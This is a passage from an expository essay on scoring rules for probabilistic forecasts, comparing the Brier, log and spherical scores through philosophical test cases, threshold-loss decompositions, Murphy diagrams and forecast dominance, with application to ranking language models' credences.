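McCutcheon defends locality with an experiment that can stop early. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Both the coin and the die may be biased. Amy and Beatrice each give heads 0.7. Amy thinks the die has a 1/3 chance of landing on six, so she gives 0.1 to tails followed by six and 0.2 to tails followed by another number. Beatrice thinks the chance of a six is 1/2, so she gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier penalty is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. Both have a log penalty of 0.357.

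McCutcheon also appeals to how evidence supports theories. Observing an outcome favours whichever theory gave it the higher probability, and only a local measure always ranks theories in that order. This is a good reason to use the log score when comparing probabilistic theories. But someone who thinks credences in false options also affect closeness to the truth will not accept that accuracy must follow this order.

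Suppose one student gives a probability of 0.50 to the right answer on a four-option question and 0.50 to a single wrong answer. A second student gives 0.45 to the right answer and divides the rest equally among the three wrong ones. The student who gave less to the right answer has the better Brier score, 0.403 against 0.500, but the worse log score, 0.799 against 0.693.

*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) compares how the Brier, spherical and log scores rank students, using five years of exams taken by 1,030 students at Stanford. The students assigned probabilities to the four options on each of 15 questions, and the instructors graded them by the log score. On the whole exam, the Brier and log rankings had a correlation of 0.991, but on single questions it was as low as 0.906. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped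 by at least 21% in rank under the Brier score. On another, nearly a third of the class would have scored below someone who had given the right answer a lower probability.

Bickel concludes that the log score is better where rank matters and students need to accept the result as fair. In the exam data, the choice of score made little difference to most students' overall rank. But individual ranks can change a lot even when two rankings are highly correlated. In an older forecasting experiment with 30 participants, Bickel found that one person rose 11 places when the Brier score replaced the log score, although the two rankings had a correlation of 0.876.

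Another advantage of the log score is that it does not depend on how an evaluator divides up a question. In another of McCutcheon's examples, one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, and another gives 1/3 and 4/5. Both treat the two events as independent, and it rains in both cities. If an evaluator scores the cities separately and adds the results, the second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.484 against 0.500. If the evaluator treats the two cities as one question with four possible answers, the first forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.750 against 0.844. Under the log score, the second forecaster has the lower penalty either way, 1.322 against 1.386. This argument applies even to true-or-false statements, because an evaluator could always combine two of them into one question.

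### The penalty for confident errors

Someone who assigns a credence of 0.99 to a falsehood has a Brier penalty of 0.980 and a log penalty of 4.6. At a credence of 0.999999, the Brier penalty rises only to 1.000, though someone betting on that credence would accept odds about ten thousand times longer. The log penalty rises to 13.8, and at a credence of exactly 1 it is infinite.

Selten thought the log score's infinite penalty far too harsh and also objected to the score's sensitivity to tiny probabilities. There is usually no good reason to call an event's probability one in ten billion instead of one in a hundred thousand, yet the difference can determine which of two theories has the better log score. McCutcheon answers that such differences hardly matter on average, because the event almost never happens. If its true probability is one in a hundred thousand, giving it one in ten billion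 adds only about 0.0001 to the expected log penalty. McCutcheon also thinks the infinite penalty is deserved, because someone with no credence in a truth would take and lose any number of bets against it.

McCutcheon's answer concerns averages over many trials, but a comparison of models uses a finite set of questions. If the unlikely event happens, the log score is 11.5 higher for the lower probability. On a test of a thousand questions, that raises the average by 0.0115, enough to reverse a close ranking. The average Brier score changes by about 0.00000002. A single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes a model's average log score infinite, however good its other answers are, so the score cannot distinguish between two models that each make one such mistake.

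An evaluator can avoid infinite scores by setting a lowest permitted credence. A limit of 0.001 caps the penalty at 6.9, and 0.000001 caps it at 13.8. McCutcheon argues for the log score without specifying which limit to use, and the choice can affect the ranking.

### Ruling out a falsehood

The best-known test case against the Brier score comes from Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, whose *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* presents it as a murder inquiry. Tom is the murderer, but a detective gives him a credence of only 1/7, and Dick and Harry 3/7 each. The detective then finds conclusive evidence that Harry is innocent, which has no bearing on whether Tom or Dick did it. The credences in Tom and Dick keep their ratio of one to three and become 1/4 and 3/4. The detective seems to have made progress, but the Brier penalty rises from 1.102 to 1.125.

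The problem can persist through a long investigation. Suppose a detective gives each innocent suspect three times the credence she gives the murderer. With ten innocent suspects left, the Brier penalty is 1.030. It rises to 1.055 with five left, 1.102 with two and 1.125 with one, then falls to zero when only the murderer remains. Lewis and Fallis argue that this can't be right, because scientists make much of their progress by eliminating false hypotheses and rarely eliminate all of them.

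A defender of the Brier score can reply that the detective was right to expect an improvement, since learning from evidence lowers the expected penalty under any strictly proper score. Lewis and Fallis accept this but say they are asking a different question, which is whether the detective's credences are in fact closer to the truth, as judged by someone who knows that Tom did it. Scoring models against an answer key addresses the same question. If one model has the detective's earlier credences and another has the later ones, which rule out Harry, the Brier score ranks the first model as more accurate.

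The log score may have the same fault, depending on its form. The local form counts only the credence in the right option. Ruling out a falsehood while keeping the ratios among the remaining credences fixed always raises that credence, unless it was zero, so the local log score improves. Proofs that incoherent credences are dominated use a summed form, which treats each option as a separate statement and adds a penalty of −ln(1 − x) for credence x in each false one. The table shows Fallis and Lewis's original case, the murder inquiry and a case they devised against the summed form, with the true option first in each.

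| Credences before and after | Brier | Local log | Summed log |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) to (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 0.875 to 0.889 | 1.386 to 1.099 | 2.367 to 2.197 |
| (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0) | 1.102 to 1.125 | 1.946 to 1.386 | 3.065 to 2.773 |
| (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) | 1.278 to 1.469 | 2.565 to 1.946 | 3.803 to 3.892 |

The summed log score fails only in the last case, where the credence in the truth is lowest. The spherical score also has a simple form and a summed form. The simple form depends on the credences in all the options, and it always improves when a false option is ruled out, if the truth has some credence. The summed form worsens in the murder inquiry, rising from 1.24 to 1.37.

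Lewis and Fallis prove that the problem affects every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up penalties for separate statements and treats truth and falsity alike. Under such a score, someone with a credence of 0.5 in a statement must expect a lower penalty from reporting 0.5 than from reporting 1, so the penalty for 0.5 must be less than the average of the penalties for being certain and right and for being certain and wrong. Giving 0.5 to each of two falsehoods therefore incurs a smaller total penalty than giving 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. If someone gives the truth a minute credence and then rules out one of the falsehoods, their credences move from nearly (0, 1/2, 1/2) to nearly (0, 1, 0), and the penalty goes up.

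Using accuracy to justify coherence is therefore difficult. The local log score passes the test but cannot support the dominance theorem, because someone who is incoherently certain of all three options gets a perfect score. Lewis and Fallis conclude that no known measure justifies both coherence and conditionalization, the standard rule for updating credences on new evidence, but they leave open the possibility that a measure that treats truth and falsity differently could. The difficulty is smaller when comparing models on multiple-choice questions, because an evaluator can require the credences in the options to add up to 1 and then use the local log score.

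### Whether the detective made progress

Dunn argues that ruling out a falsehood doesn't always bring someone closer to the truth, because some falsehoods are nearer the truth than others. Suppose X, Y and Z are all true. Someone gives 0.8 to "Y and Z but not X" and 0.19 to "X but neither Y nor Z", and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the three other combinations in which X is true. When they learn that X is true, their credence in X rises from 0.2 to 1, but their credences in Y and Z both fall from 0.81 to 0.03. They have ruled out a falsehood that was mostly right and moved most of their credence to one that is mostly wrong. Dunn calls this a bad trade. The Brier score also gets worse, while the local log score improves.

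The Brier score over the eight combinations gets this case right by luck. If Y had been false and X and Z true, the same change would have made the person more accurate about two of the three statements. But the Brier penalties over the combinations would have been the same, so the score would still have got worse. Dunn therefore proposes scoring statements instead of combinations and giving most of the weight to the basic statements X, Y and Z. The weights depend on the scorer's interests. Dunn recommends using a strictly proper score but does not choose between Brier and log.

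The philosopher Graham Oddie argues that no proper score can take nearness to the truth into account, because every proper score violates his principle of Proximity. Under this principle, moving all of one's credence in falsehoods to the falsehood nearest the truth should never increase inaccuracy. Suppose it will be both rainy and windy, and a forecaster gives 1/3 each to rain without wind, wind without rain, and neither. The forecaster then becomes certain of rain without wind, which is half right. The sum of the Brier penalties for "it will rain" and "it will be windy" rises from 0.889 to 1.

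Dunn answers that Proximity is false. The forecaster is now right about the rain but also certain that there will be no wind. Spreading credence over several false options would have been more cautious. This reply also applies to the murder inquiry, where no suspect is nearer the truth than another. On Dunn's view, the detective is worse off because a credence of 3/4 in Dick is too great a commitment to one falsehood.

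Lewis and Fallis grant that concentrating credence on one falsehood is bad if the credence in the truth stays the same. But in the murder inquiry, the credences in Tom and Dick both rise by a factor of 1.75. They regard such a proportional rise as neutral between Tom and Dick, so eliminating Harry makes the overall change an improvement.

Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, questions this use of factors. If we compare differences instead, Tom gains 0.11 and Dick gains 0.32, so the evidence supports the falsehood more. Park considers two versions of the principle that evidence favouring the truth should not make credences less accurate. One applies when the credence in the truth rises by at least as large a factor as the credence in any falsehood, and the other when it rises by at least as large an amount. The table shows whether each score can get worse under each condition.

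| Score | Truth rises by the largest factor | Truth rises by the largest amount |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | Can get worse | Never gets worse |
| Local log | Never gets worse | Never gets worse |
| Summed log | Can get worse | Never gets worse |
| Simple spherical | Never gets worse | Can get worse |
| Summed spherical | Can get worse | Can get worse |

Park prefers to compare changes in credence by their amounts, and gives the example of a card drawn from a shuffled deck and a lottery ticket. The card is a heart and the ticket wins, but someone learns only that the card is not black. If the ticket had a 1 in 100 chance of winning, their credence in the truth rises only from 0.0025 to 0.005, while their credence in a diamond rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The Brier penalty rises from 1.369 to 1.485. If the ticket had an even chance, the penalty falls from 1.094 to 0.875. Park thinks a measure should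 be sensitive in this way to how specific the truth is.

Park shows that the case against the Brier score depends on a disputable choice between comparing changes in probability by factor and comparing them by amount. But the evidence that Harry is innocent would be equally likely whether Tom or Dick did it, which is a strong reason to call it neutral between them. Comparing amounts makes the evidence favour Dick only because the detective already suspected Dick more. The local log score does best here because it never gets worse under either comparison.

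### Cases from the history of science

Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson argue in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (2024) that such cases are common in real science. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through a stationary ether, the substance physicists thought carried light, and found none. This was evidence against a stationary ether but not against another false theory, that the Earth drags the ether along with it. Lewis and colleagues suppose that a scientist at the time gave a probability of 0.04 to the truth, that there is no ether, and 0.48 to each of the false theories.

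They treat other episodes the same way. Foucault's measurements of the speed of light in 1850 eliminated Newton's particle theory in favour of Huygens's wave theory, though light consists of photons. In the 1840s Semmelweis showed that hand-washing prevented childbed fever. This eliminated the theory that bad air caused it, but he wrongly blamed particles from corpses instead of microbes. Studies around 1999 ruled out a vaccine as a cause of autism but left open whether it had other environmental causes. The table gives the starting credences they use, with the truth first and the eliminated theory last, and the Brier penalties calculated from unrounded final credences.

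| Episode | Credences before | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson and Morley | 0.04, 0.48, 0.48 | 1.382 | 1.704 |
| Foucault | 0.04, 0.76, 0.20 | 1.539 | 1.805 |
| Semmelweis | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 | 1.656 | 1.805 |
| Vaccines and autism | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.555 | 0.554 |

The vaccine case was meant to answer Dunn, because no falsehood in it ends up with a credence much above a half. Lewis and colleagues report that the penalty rises to 0.562, but that increase comes from rounding the final credences to 0.47 and 0.53. Without rounding, the penalty falls slightly, so the case is not a counterexample. With slightly different starting credences, such as 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, it would be one, because the penalty rises from 0.665 to 0.670. They also give an example with eleven hypotheses in which no falsehood ends much above 0.1 and the penalty rises, but only from 0.90905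 to 0.90907. The large increases all come from cases in which a scientist ends up more than 90% confident of a false theory, and Dunn's reply is most plausible in those cases.

Dunn's weights help in some of these cases. In the Semmelweis case, the Brier penalty falls from 3.264 to 1.960 if the score counts only "the disease travels on hands", "microbes carry it" and their negations. In the Foucault case, the same method counts whether light comes in discrete units and whether it obeys a wave equation. The particle and wave theories each get one of these right, so neither is nearer the truth, and the penalty still rises, from 1.312 to 1.904. The method does not apply to Michelson and Morley, because the question of whether the Earth drags the ether does not arise if there is no ether.

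The philosophers estimated the starting credences themselves, though the result does not depend on the exact values in the cases of Foucault or Michelson and Morley. Lewis and colleagues conclude that either the Brier score does not measure accuracy or accuracy is not the only thing that makes credences better. They lean towards the second option.

### One true measure or several

McCutcheon holds that the log score is probably the only serious contender. Dunn accepts a family of measures, with weights that depend on people's interests. In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) tries to explain accuracy without starting from a numerical measure. On this account, credences are accurate to the extent that they support true guesses when someone has to choose between a truth and a falsehood.

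Horowitz's account shows why people disagree about the murder inquiry. If the detective had to choose between Tom and Harry, the new evidence would change the guess from Harry to Tom, who is guilty. But it would also raise the detective's credence that Dick did it from 3/7 to 3/4, which would change a correct guess that he didn't into a wrong guess that he did. The detective gains one true guess and loses another, so an overall verdict requires deciding how much each question counts.

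Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, argue from educational testing that accuracy alone cannot determine which measure to use. Marking schemes all reward accuracy, so teachers choose between them with other aims in mind. Some schemes deduct marks for errors to discourage guessing, which may be better for trainee doctors. Others let students stake more marks on answers they are sure of, which rewards knowing the limits of one's knowledge.

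Daoust and Côté-Bouchard extend the argument to credences with two formulas that are truth-directed but not proper. One raises the distance from the truth to the power 3/2, and the other cubes it. If someone knows that a statement has a 0.7 chance of being true, a credence of about 0.84 gets the best expected score under the first formula, and a credence of about 0.60 does under the second. They suggest that the first might suit people who ought to take risks and the second people who ought to be cautious. They conclude that anyone who values only accuracy has no grounds for insisting on proper scores.

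A defender of a single measure can answer that a marking scheme is an incentive, which a teacher may use to encourage caution without supposing that cautious answers are closer to the truth. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that even if we know exactly what a student believes, and agree that 0.8 in a truth is more accurate than 0.7, we still have to choose how to score the difference. They are right that the ranking leaves this choice open, but that does not show that the choice must depend on aims such as caution. The defender can accept that caution is valuable and insist on measuring it separately. A score that rewards a credence of 0.60 in a statement with a known chance of 0.7 then looks like a mixture of accuracy and caution, not a second kind of accuracy.

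That answer supports proper scores as a class, but both the Brier and log scores are proper. To choose between them, the defender still needs a reason to accept either locality or symmetry. The arguments for locality are stronger on multiple-choice questions, where it also avoids the elimination cases. On separate true-or-false statements, locality does not distinguish between the scores, so the defender has to rely on the log score's consistency when questions are combined and accept its unlimited penalty.

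## When every reasonable score gives the same ranking

For some pairs of models, every proper score ranks the same model first, so nobody needs to choose between the Brier and log scores. This is simple to check on true-or-false questions because, by a theorem, every proper score is a weighted sum of simple losses. Each loss counts the mistakes of someone who acts on a statement only if its probability is above a fixed threshold.

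### Proper scores as sums of threshold losses

Suppose frost tonight could destroy a fruit grower's $10,000 crop, and protecting it costs $3,000. The grower should pay if the probability of frost is above 0.3. If the grower pays and there is no frost, the mistake costs $3,000. If the grower doesn't pay and frost comes, the mistake costs $7,000, because protection would have limited the loss to $3,000. The two mistakes cost 0.3 and 0.7 of the crop's value.

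For any threshold t, the threshold loss is t for a false statement with a credence above t, 1 − t for a true statement with a credence of t or less, and zero otherwise. A forecaster with credence p has an expected loss of (1 − p)t if they report a number above t and p(1 − t) if they report t or less. The first is smaller exactly when p is above t, so reporting p always minimizes expected loss. Each threshold loss is therefore proper, but not strictly proper, because all reports on the same side of t get the same penalty.

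Adding up threshold losses with different weights produces other proper scores. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, a credence of x has these penalties:

- if the statement is true, ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt
- if the statement is false, ∫₀ˣ t w(t) dt

If w(t) = 2 at every threshold, the integrals are the Brier penalties, (1 − x)² and x². If w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), they are the log penalties, −ln x and −ln(1 − x).

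Every proper score for true-or-false statements has this form, apart from a few technical exceptions. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace this theorem to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Mark Schervish in 1989. The proof is short for a smooth score. Let T(x) be the penalty for credence x in a true statement and F(x) the penalty in a false one. Propriety means that pT(x) + (1 − p)F(x) is lowest at x = p, so pT′(p) = −(1 − p)F′(p). If we define w(p) as F′(p)/p, then F′(p) = p w(p) and T′(p) = −(1 − p)w(p), and integrating these gives the two formulas. Absolute error has no such weights. Its penalties change at a constant rate, so w(p) would have to equal both 1/p and 1/(1 − p), which is possible only at p = 0.5.

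The table lists the weights of four scores. Multiplying a score by a constant multiplies its weights too, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Score | Weight at t = 0.01 | Weight at t = 0.5 | Weight at t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | 101 | 4 | 101 |
| Spherical | 1.03 | 2.83 | 1.03 |
| Percent correct | 0 | All the weight | 0 |

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that the same quantities determine how heavily a score penalizes small errors. If a forecaster's report is slightly off from the true probability p, the extra expected penalty is about half of w(p) times the squared error. The log score therefore penalizes an error of 0.001 roughly 25 times as much when the true probability is 0.01 as when it is 0.5. The Brier score penalizes it equally in both cases. The spherical score penalizes it most near 0.5, which could suit finely balanced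 questions such as whether a coin is slightly biased.

In a benchmark that allows abstentions, scoring with an error penalty of k is equivalent to using a threshold loss. If a model asserts a statement whenever its credence exceeds k/(1 + k), its total score is the number of true statements on the test minus (1 + k) times its total loss at that threshold. For models facing the same statements, choosing k therefore puts all the weight on one threshold.

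### Why the Brier and log scores disagree about models A and B

The theorem explains the reversal in the example of ten true statements. Model A gives each statement a credence of 0.6, while model B gives nine of them 0.95 and the tenth 0.001. Since every statement is true, a model loses 1 − t on each statement to which it gives a credence of t or less. The table shows the average losses.

| Threshold t | A's average loss | B's average loss |
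|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.099 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.070 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.040 |
| 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

A does better at thresholds from 0.001 up to 0.6, where its credences lead to the right action on all ten statements and B's lead to the wrong action on the tenth. B does better from 0.6 up to 0.95, where A's credences are too low to act on. Below 0.001 neither model loses anything, and from 0.95 upwards both lose the same amount.

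Integrating over the thresholds recovers the original scores. A loses 1 − t at every threshold from 0.6 to 1, which gives a Brier score of 0.4² = 0.160 and a log score of −ln 0.6 = 0.511. The same calculation for B gives 0.102 and 0.737. Splitting the difference between the models at 0.6 shows where each one gains its advantage:

- Brier, thresholds below 0.6: A gains 0.1 × (0.999² − 0.4²) = 0.084.
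- Brier, thresholds above 0.6: B gains 0.9 × (0.4² − 0.05²) = 0.142.
- Log, thresholds below 0.6: A gains 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.001) = 0.640.
- Log, thresholds above 0.6: B gains 0.9 × ln(0.95/0.6) = 0.414.

Both scores therefore rank the models the same way at each threshold and differ only in how much weight they give it. Thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 contribute 0.230 to A's advantage under the log score, slightly more than its total lead of 0.226, but only 0.002 under the Brier score. Suppose the tenth statement is "this mushroom is poisonous". Someone who would eat the mushroom only if its chance of being poisonous were below 1 in 200 has a threshold in this range, and would eat it if they relied on B's credence of 0.001. Someone who never makes such decisions has no reason to let these thresholds determine the ranking.

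*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) confirms the log weights in a simulation of betting with combined forecasts. A rule that averages probabilities fell short of an oracle by 0.0891 bits per round, whether the shortfall was calculated directly from the bets or by adding up weighted threshold losses.

### Forecast dominance and Murphy diagrams

If one model's average loss is no higher than another's at any threshold, the first model scores at least as well under every proper score, however the thresholds are weighted. This is called forecast dominance. It compares models across all proper scores, given the actual facts or what can be expected of them on average. Accuracy dominance instead uses a single measure and compares across the different ways the facts could turn out.

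Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss against the threshold. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who used similar plots in 1977. A forecaster dominates if their curve is never above the other's. If the curves cross, some proper scores favour one forecaster and some favour the other. The area under a curve is half the Brier score. On a finite set of questions, an evaluator need only compare the curves at the credences the two forecasters gave and just below them, because the gap between the curves is linear between those points.

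One model can dominate another even if it is further from the truth on some statements. Suppose two statements are true, and model F gives them credences of 0.9 and 0.5 while model G gives them 0.4 and 0.8. G is closer to the truth on the second statement. But F's higher credence exceeds G's higher one, and F's lower credence exceeds G's lower one, so at any threshold F places at least as many of the true statements above it as G does. F therefore does better under every proper score. For example, its average Brier score is 0.130 against G's 0.200, and its average log score is 0.399 against 0.570, where lower is better.

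Under this weaker condition, the ranking can depend on how much each statement counts. If the second statement counts three times as much as the first, F's loss at a threshold of 0.6 is 0.30 and G's is 0.10, so F no longer dominates. An evaluator who uses forecast dominance therefore still has to decide how much weight to give each statement, even though they don't have to choose a formula.

The method also works only for questions with two possible answers. Ehm and colleagues explain that with three or more options there is no comparable list of simple losses, because the scores that cannot be broken down further are so numerous that one lies arbitrarily close to any proper score. An evaluator can turn each multiple-choice answer into a separate true-or-false statement and draw a Murphy diagram for those statements, but the diagram covers only scores that add up penalties for separate statements.

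### When one forecaster must dominate another

Some conditions guarantee dominance. A forecast is ideal, relative to some body of information, if it is the true probability of the event given that information. Ehm and colleagues cite a proof by Holzmann and Eulert that if two forecasts are ideal and one uses all the other's information plus more, the better-informed forecast dominates. Tsyplakov extended this to show that an ideal forecast dominates any forecast, ideal or not, that uses only the same information or part of it.

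Something like this seems to happen with forecasts of American recessions. Ehm and colleagues compared a survey of professional forecasters with a statistical model that uses the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the survey had a lower average loss at every threshold, though the difference was clearly larger than chance only at low thresholds. They attribute the survey's advantage partly to news from the current quarter, which the model did not include. A forecaster that dominates on one set of questions may not dominate on others.

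One calibrated forecaster can have a better expected score than another under every strictly proper rule without having all the other's information. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives an example in which Alice wants to know whether her team won and thinks the probability is 0.5. She trusts both Carol, who will give a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, and Bob, who will give 0.6 or 0.4. Carol has the better expected score under every strictly proper rule. Her expected Brier score is 0.16 to Bob's 0.24, and her expected log score is 0.500 to his 0.673.

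The reason is that anyone who hears Carol's forecast can produce one as good as Bob's by adding noise. When Carol says 0.8, they roll a die and say 0.6 if it lands on one to four, and 0.4 otherwise. When she says 0.2, they say 0.4 on one to four, and 0.6 otherwise. The team wins 60% of the time when this procedure gives 0.6, so the forecasts are calibrated and match Bob's in the long run. Statisticians then call Carol's forecasts sufficient for Bob's. DeGroot and Fienberg proved in 1983 that one calibrated forecaster dominates another exactly when this kind of imitation is possible. Krüger and Ziegel (2019), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, express the condition in terms of spread and generalize it beyond yes-or-no events. The better forecaster's forecasts have the same average as the other's but vary more, in a precise sense called convex order.

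Calibration alone does not guarantee that every reasonable score will give the same ranking. In another of Levinstein's cases, Alice can find out who is pitching, which will move her credence in a win from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25. Or she can make an inquiry that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise tells her nothing. Her credences will be calibrated either way. Lower scores are better, and finding out the pitcher has the better expected Brier score (0.1875 to 0.2) but the worse expected log score (0.562 to 0.555). Finding out the pitcher is more useful for decision thresholds between about 0.31 and 0.69, and the other inquiry is more useful outside that range. A person's choice of score can therefore affect which evidence they collect.

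Spread counts in a forecaster's favour only if the forecasts are calibrated. A model that rounds every credence to 0 or 1 has forecasts as spread out as possible, but its certainty may be unjustified. Krüger and Ziegel cite the economist Andrew Patton's finding that rankings generally depend on the choice of score when forecasts rest on different information or come from misspecified models. Krüger and Ziegel prove that dominance can still hold between some uncalibrated forecasts, but guaranteeing it requires further assumptions.

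Language models from different companies are trained on different text, and the studies of confidence described earlier found that their credences are often badly calibrated. An evaluator comparing these models therefore can't assume that any of the general guarantees holds, and has to check the data for dominance.

### How often real forecasters can be ranked

In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers used several strictly proper scores to rank 10 people who had all given probabilities for the same 21 world events on a public forecasting website. The Brier and log rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, and the two scores ranked 21 of the 45 pairs of forecasters in opposite orders. One forecaster was third by Brier and last by log. Another was sixth by Brier, second by log, and first under a score that gives most weight to thresholds around 0.8.

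Merkle and Steyvers could not publish the real forecasts, so they released an artificial set with similar properties. Ehm and colleagues drew Murphy diagrams for this set and found that forecaster 3 dominated forecasters 6 and 8, and forecaster 5 dominated forecaster 10. In the other 42 pairs, neither forecaster dominated the other. Forecaster 3 had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but forecasters 2, 5, 7 and 9 each had the lowest loss at some other thresholds.

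Forecaster 5 dominates forecaster 10 even though forecaster 10 was closer to the truth on five of the 21 events. Forecaster 5 was closer on fourteen, and they tied on two. If we sort each forecaster's probabilities for the events that happened, forecaster 5's are at least as high at every position in the list. If we do the same for the events that did not happen, forecaster 5's are at least as low at every position. So forecaster 10's successes do not outweigh forecaster 5's at any threshold.

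In Bickel's exam data, by contrast, the Brier and log rankings were almost perfectly correlated. One likely reason is that the students knew the log score would determine their marks, which gave them a strong incentive to avoid extreme probabilities. In the artificial set, forecaster 1 gave a probability of zero to 16 of the 21 events, and two of those events happened. Merkle and Steyvers replaced zeros with 0.0001 to keep the log score finite, but those two events still account for 82% of forecaster 1's total. With only 21 events and 10 people, a few such mistakes can change the ranking a great deal.

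Merkle and Steyvers made a larger comparison, using 624 people who had each forecast at least eight events. They tested the "wisdom of crowds", the idea that the average of many people's forecasts beats most individuals. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of the 624, or 83%. They then tried a strictly proper score that puts most of its weight on low thresholds, so that its harshest penalties are for giving a low probability to something that happens. Under that score, the average beat only 333, or 53%. Averages were good at predicting that nothing would change, but did worse when something changed.

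That score is unusual. Merkle and Steyvers point out that, although it is strictly proper, it barely distinguishes between forecasts from 0.7 to 1, and they do not recommend it for general use. They advise evaluators to decide first how serious false alarms are relative to missed events. Once that ratio is fixed, the remaining choices usually affect the ranking less, provided the ratio is not too extreme. But this advice does not settle the choice between the Brier and log scores, because the weights of both are symmetric around 0.5.

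Evidence from other fields also suggests that dominance is uncommon. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, study predictions of quantities such as insurance claims. They prove that, for calibrated predictions, Murphy curves cross as many times as the corresponding Lorenz curves, which economists use to compare inequality. They write that it is very rare in practice for two Lorenz curves not to cross.

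Some evaluators use a different kind of measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher credence than a randomly chosen false one. Delong and Wüthrich quote an analysis by Hand and Anagnostopoulos showing that AUC amounts to averaging threshold losses with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. So although AUC seems to avoid the choice of thresholds, it may weight two models' mistakes differently. It also doesn't measure calibration, since halving all of a model's credences leaves its AUC unchanged.

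### Scores as summaries of decisions

If no forecaster dominates, someone has to choose the weights. Levinstein argues that they should reflect the decisions a person expects to face. The weight on each threshold is the person's estimate of how likely it is to come up, multiplied by their estimate of how much will be at stake. Averaging the losses with these weights gives the expected practical loss from relying on a credence, and by Schervish's theorem the result is always a proper score. It is strictly proper as long as the person does not rule out any range of thresholds.

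This explains why a rational person would use a proper score, which has been hard to justify by appeal to accuracy alone. It also shows what kind of decision each familiar score suits. The Brier score suits someone who will be offered a bet on a statement with a fixed prize and a random price, every price being equally likely. The log score suits someone whose important decisions involve probabilities near 0 or 1. The spherical score suits someone who mostly needs to judge whether a statement is more likely true than false.

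Real decisions fit none of these exactly. Levinstein considers the chance that a house will burn down within a year. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a lot to someone buying insurance, so the log score is roughly right in that range. Whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million makes no practical difference, but the log score still gives that gap a lot of weight. Decisions about rain usually depend on whether its probability is above or below about a half, and the spherical score fits them better. The best overall measure for a single person may therefore combine different formulas for different statements.

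Douven and Marjieh (2026) used a large set of probability judgements to test which scores best predict whether people make correct yes-or-no judgements when they believe any claim they give a probability above a given threshold. They compared the Brier, log and spherical scores, absolute error and a family of power rules. No score was best at every threshold. The spherical score did best at lower thresholds and a rule called Power 3 at higher ones, while Brier and log were rarely the best. Much of a score's success came from rewarding calibration and sharpness (the tendency to give probabilities near 0 or 1), but the spherical and Brier scores had some predictive power beyond that.

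The result fits the threshold theorem, since a score that spreads its weight over many thresholds is only a rough guide to performance at one. Someone who knows their threshold can add up the losses there instead. The study is most relevant to people who need one general score but expect to use it for yes-or-no judgements. It cannot show that the best predictor is also the best measure of accuracy, because it takes correct yes-or-no judgements as the goal. Someone who thinks accuracy is how close the credences themselves are to the truth would not accept that goal.

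The same disagreement arises over Levinstein's account, which makes a person's accuracy depend on their plans. Two people with the same credences about the same facts could differ in accuracy because one sells insurance and the other bets on football. A credence about whether the Sahara contains an odd number of grains of sand has almost no effect on a person's accuracy, because hardly anyone will have to act on it. This is a reasonable way to measure how useful a credence is, but a model's truthfulness should not change when a different person reads its answer. Levinstein acknowledges that the account will not satisfy people who want a purely epistemic measure, one that doesn't depend on practical value, and leaves open whether such a measure can succeed.

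A defender of a purely epistemic measure can accept the theorem without accepting this interpretation. The theorem shows that any proper score is equivalent to a weighted sum over thresholds, not that decisions make accuracy valuable. But a defender who chooses a single score also chooses a set of weights, and must justify them without appealing to decisions.

What counts as equal weighting depends on the scale, so equal weights are not a neutral choice. The Brier score gives equal weight to equal ranges of probability, while the log score does so for equal ranges of log odds, the natural logarithm of t/(1 − t). Thresholds between even odds and 10 to 1 have the same total weight as those between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 under the log score, but about five times as much under the Brier score. Probability is more familiar, and log odds have the advantage that independent pieces of evidence add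 up on them, but neither fact shows that one scale is the right one for measuring distance from the truth.

Purely epistemic axioms have not settled the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes conditions by Williams and Pettigrew that allow every continuous, strictly proper score that sums over statements, so they do not fix the weights. The axioms that single out the Brier score depend on contested assumptions about distance.

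Someone who finds no reason to prefer one set of weights could call one model more accurate than another only when it dominates the other, and leave all other pairs unranked. Pettigrew considers a similar view, that inaccuracy is a vague notion, when discussing Bronfman's objection. This rule would leave models A and B unranked, along with 42 of the 45 pairs in the artificial set of forecasters. A Murphy diagram can still support a narrower claim about such pairs, for example that B is at least as good as A for anyone who acts only on credences above 0.6.

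## Published rankings of models that may answer or abstain

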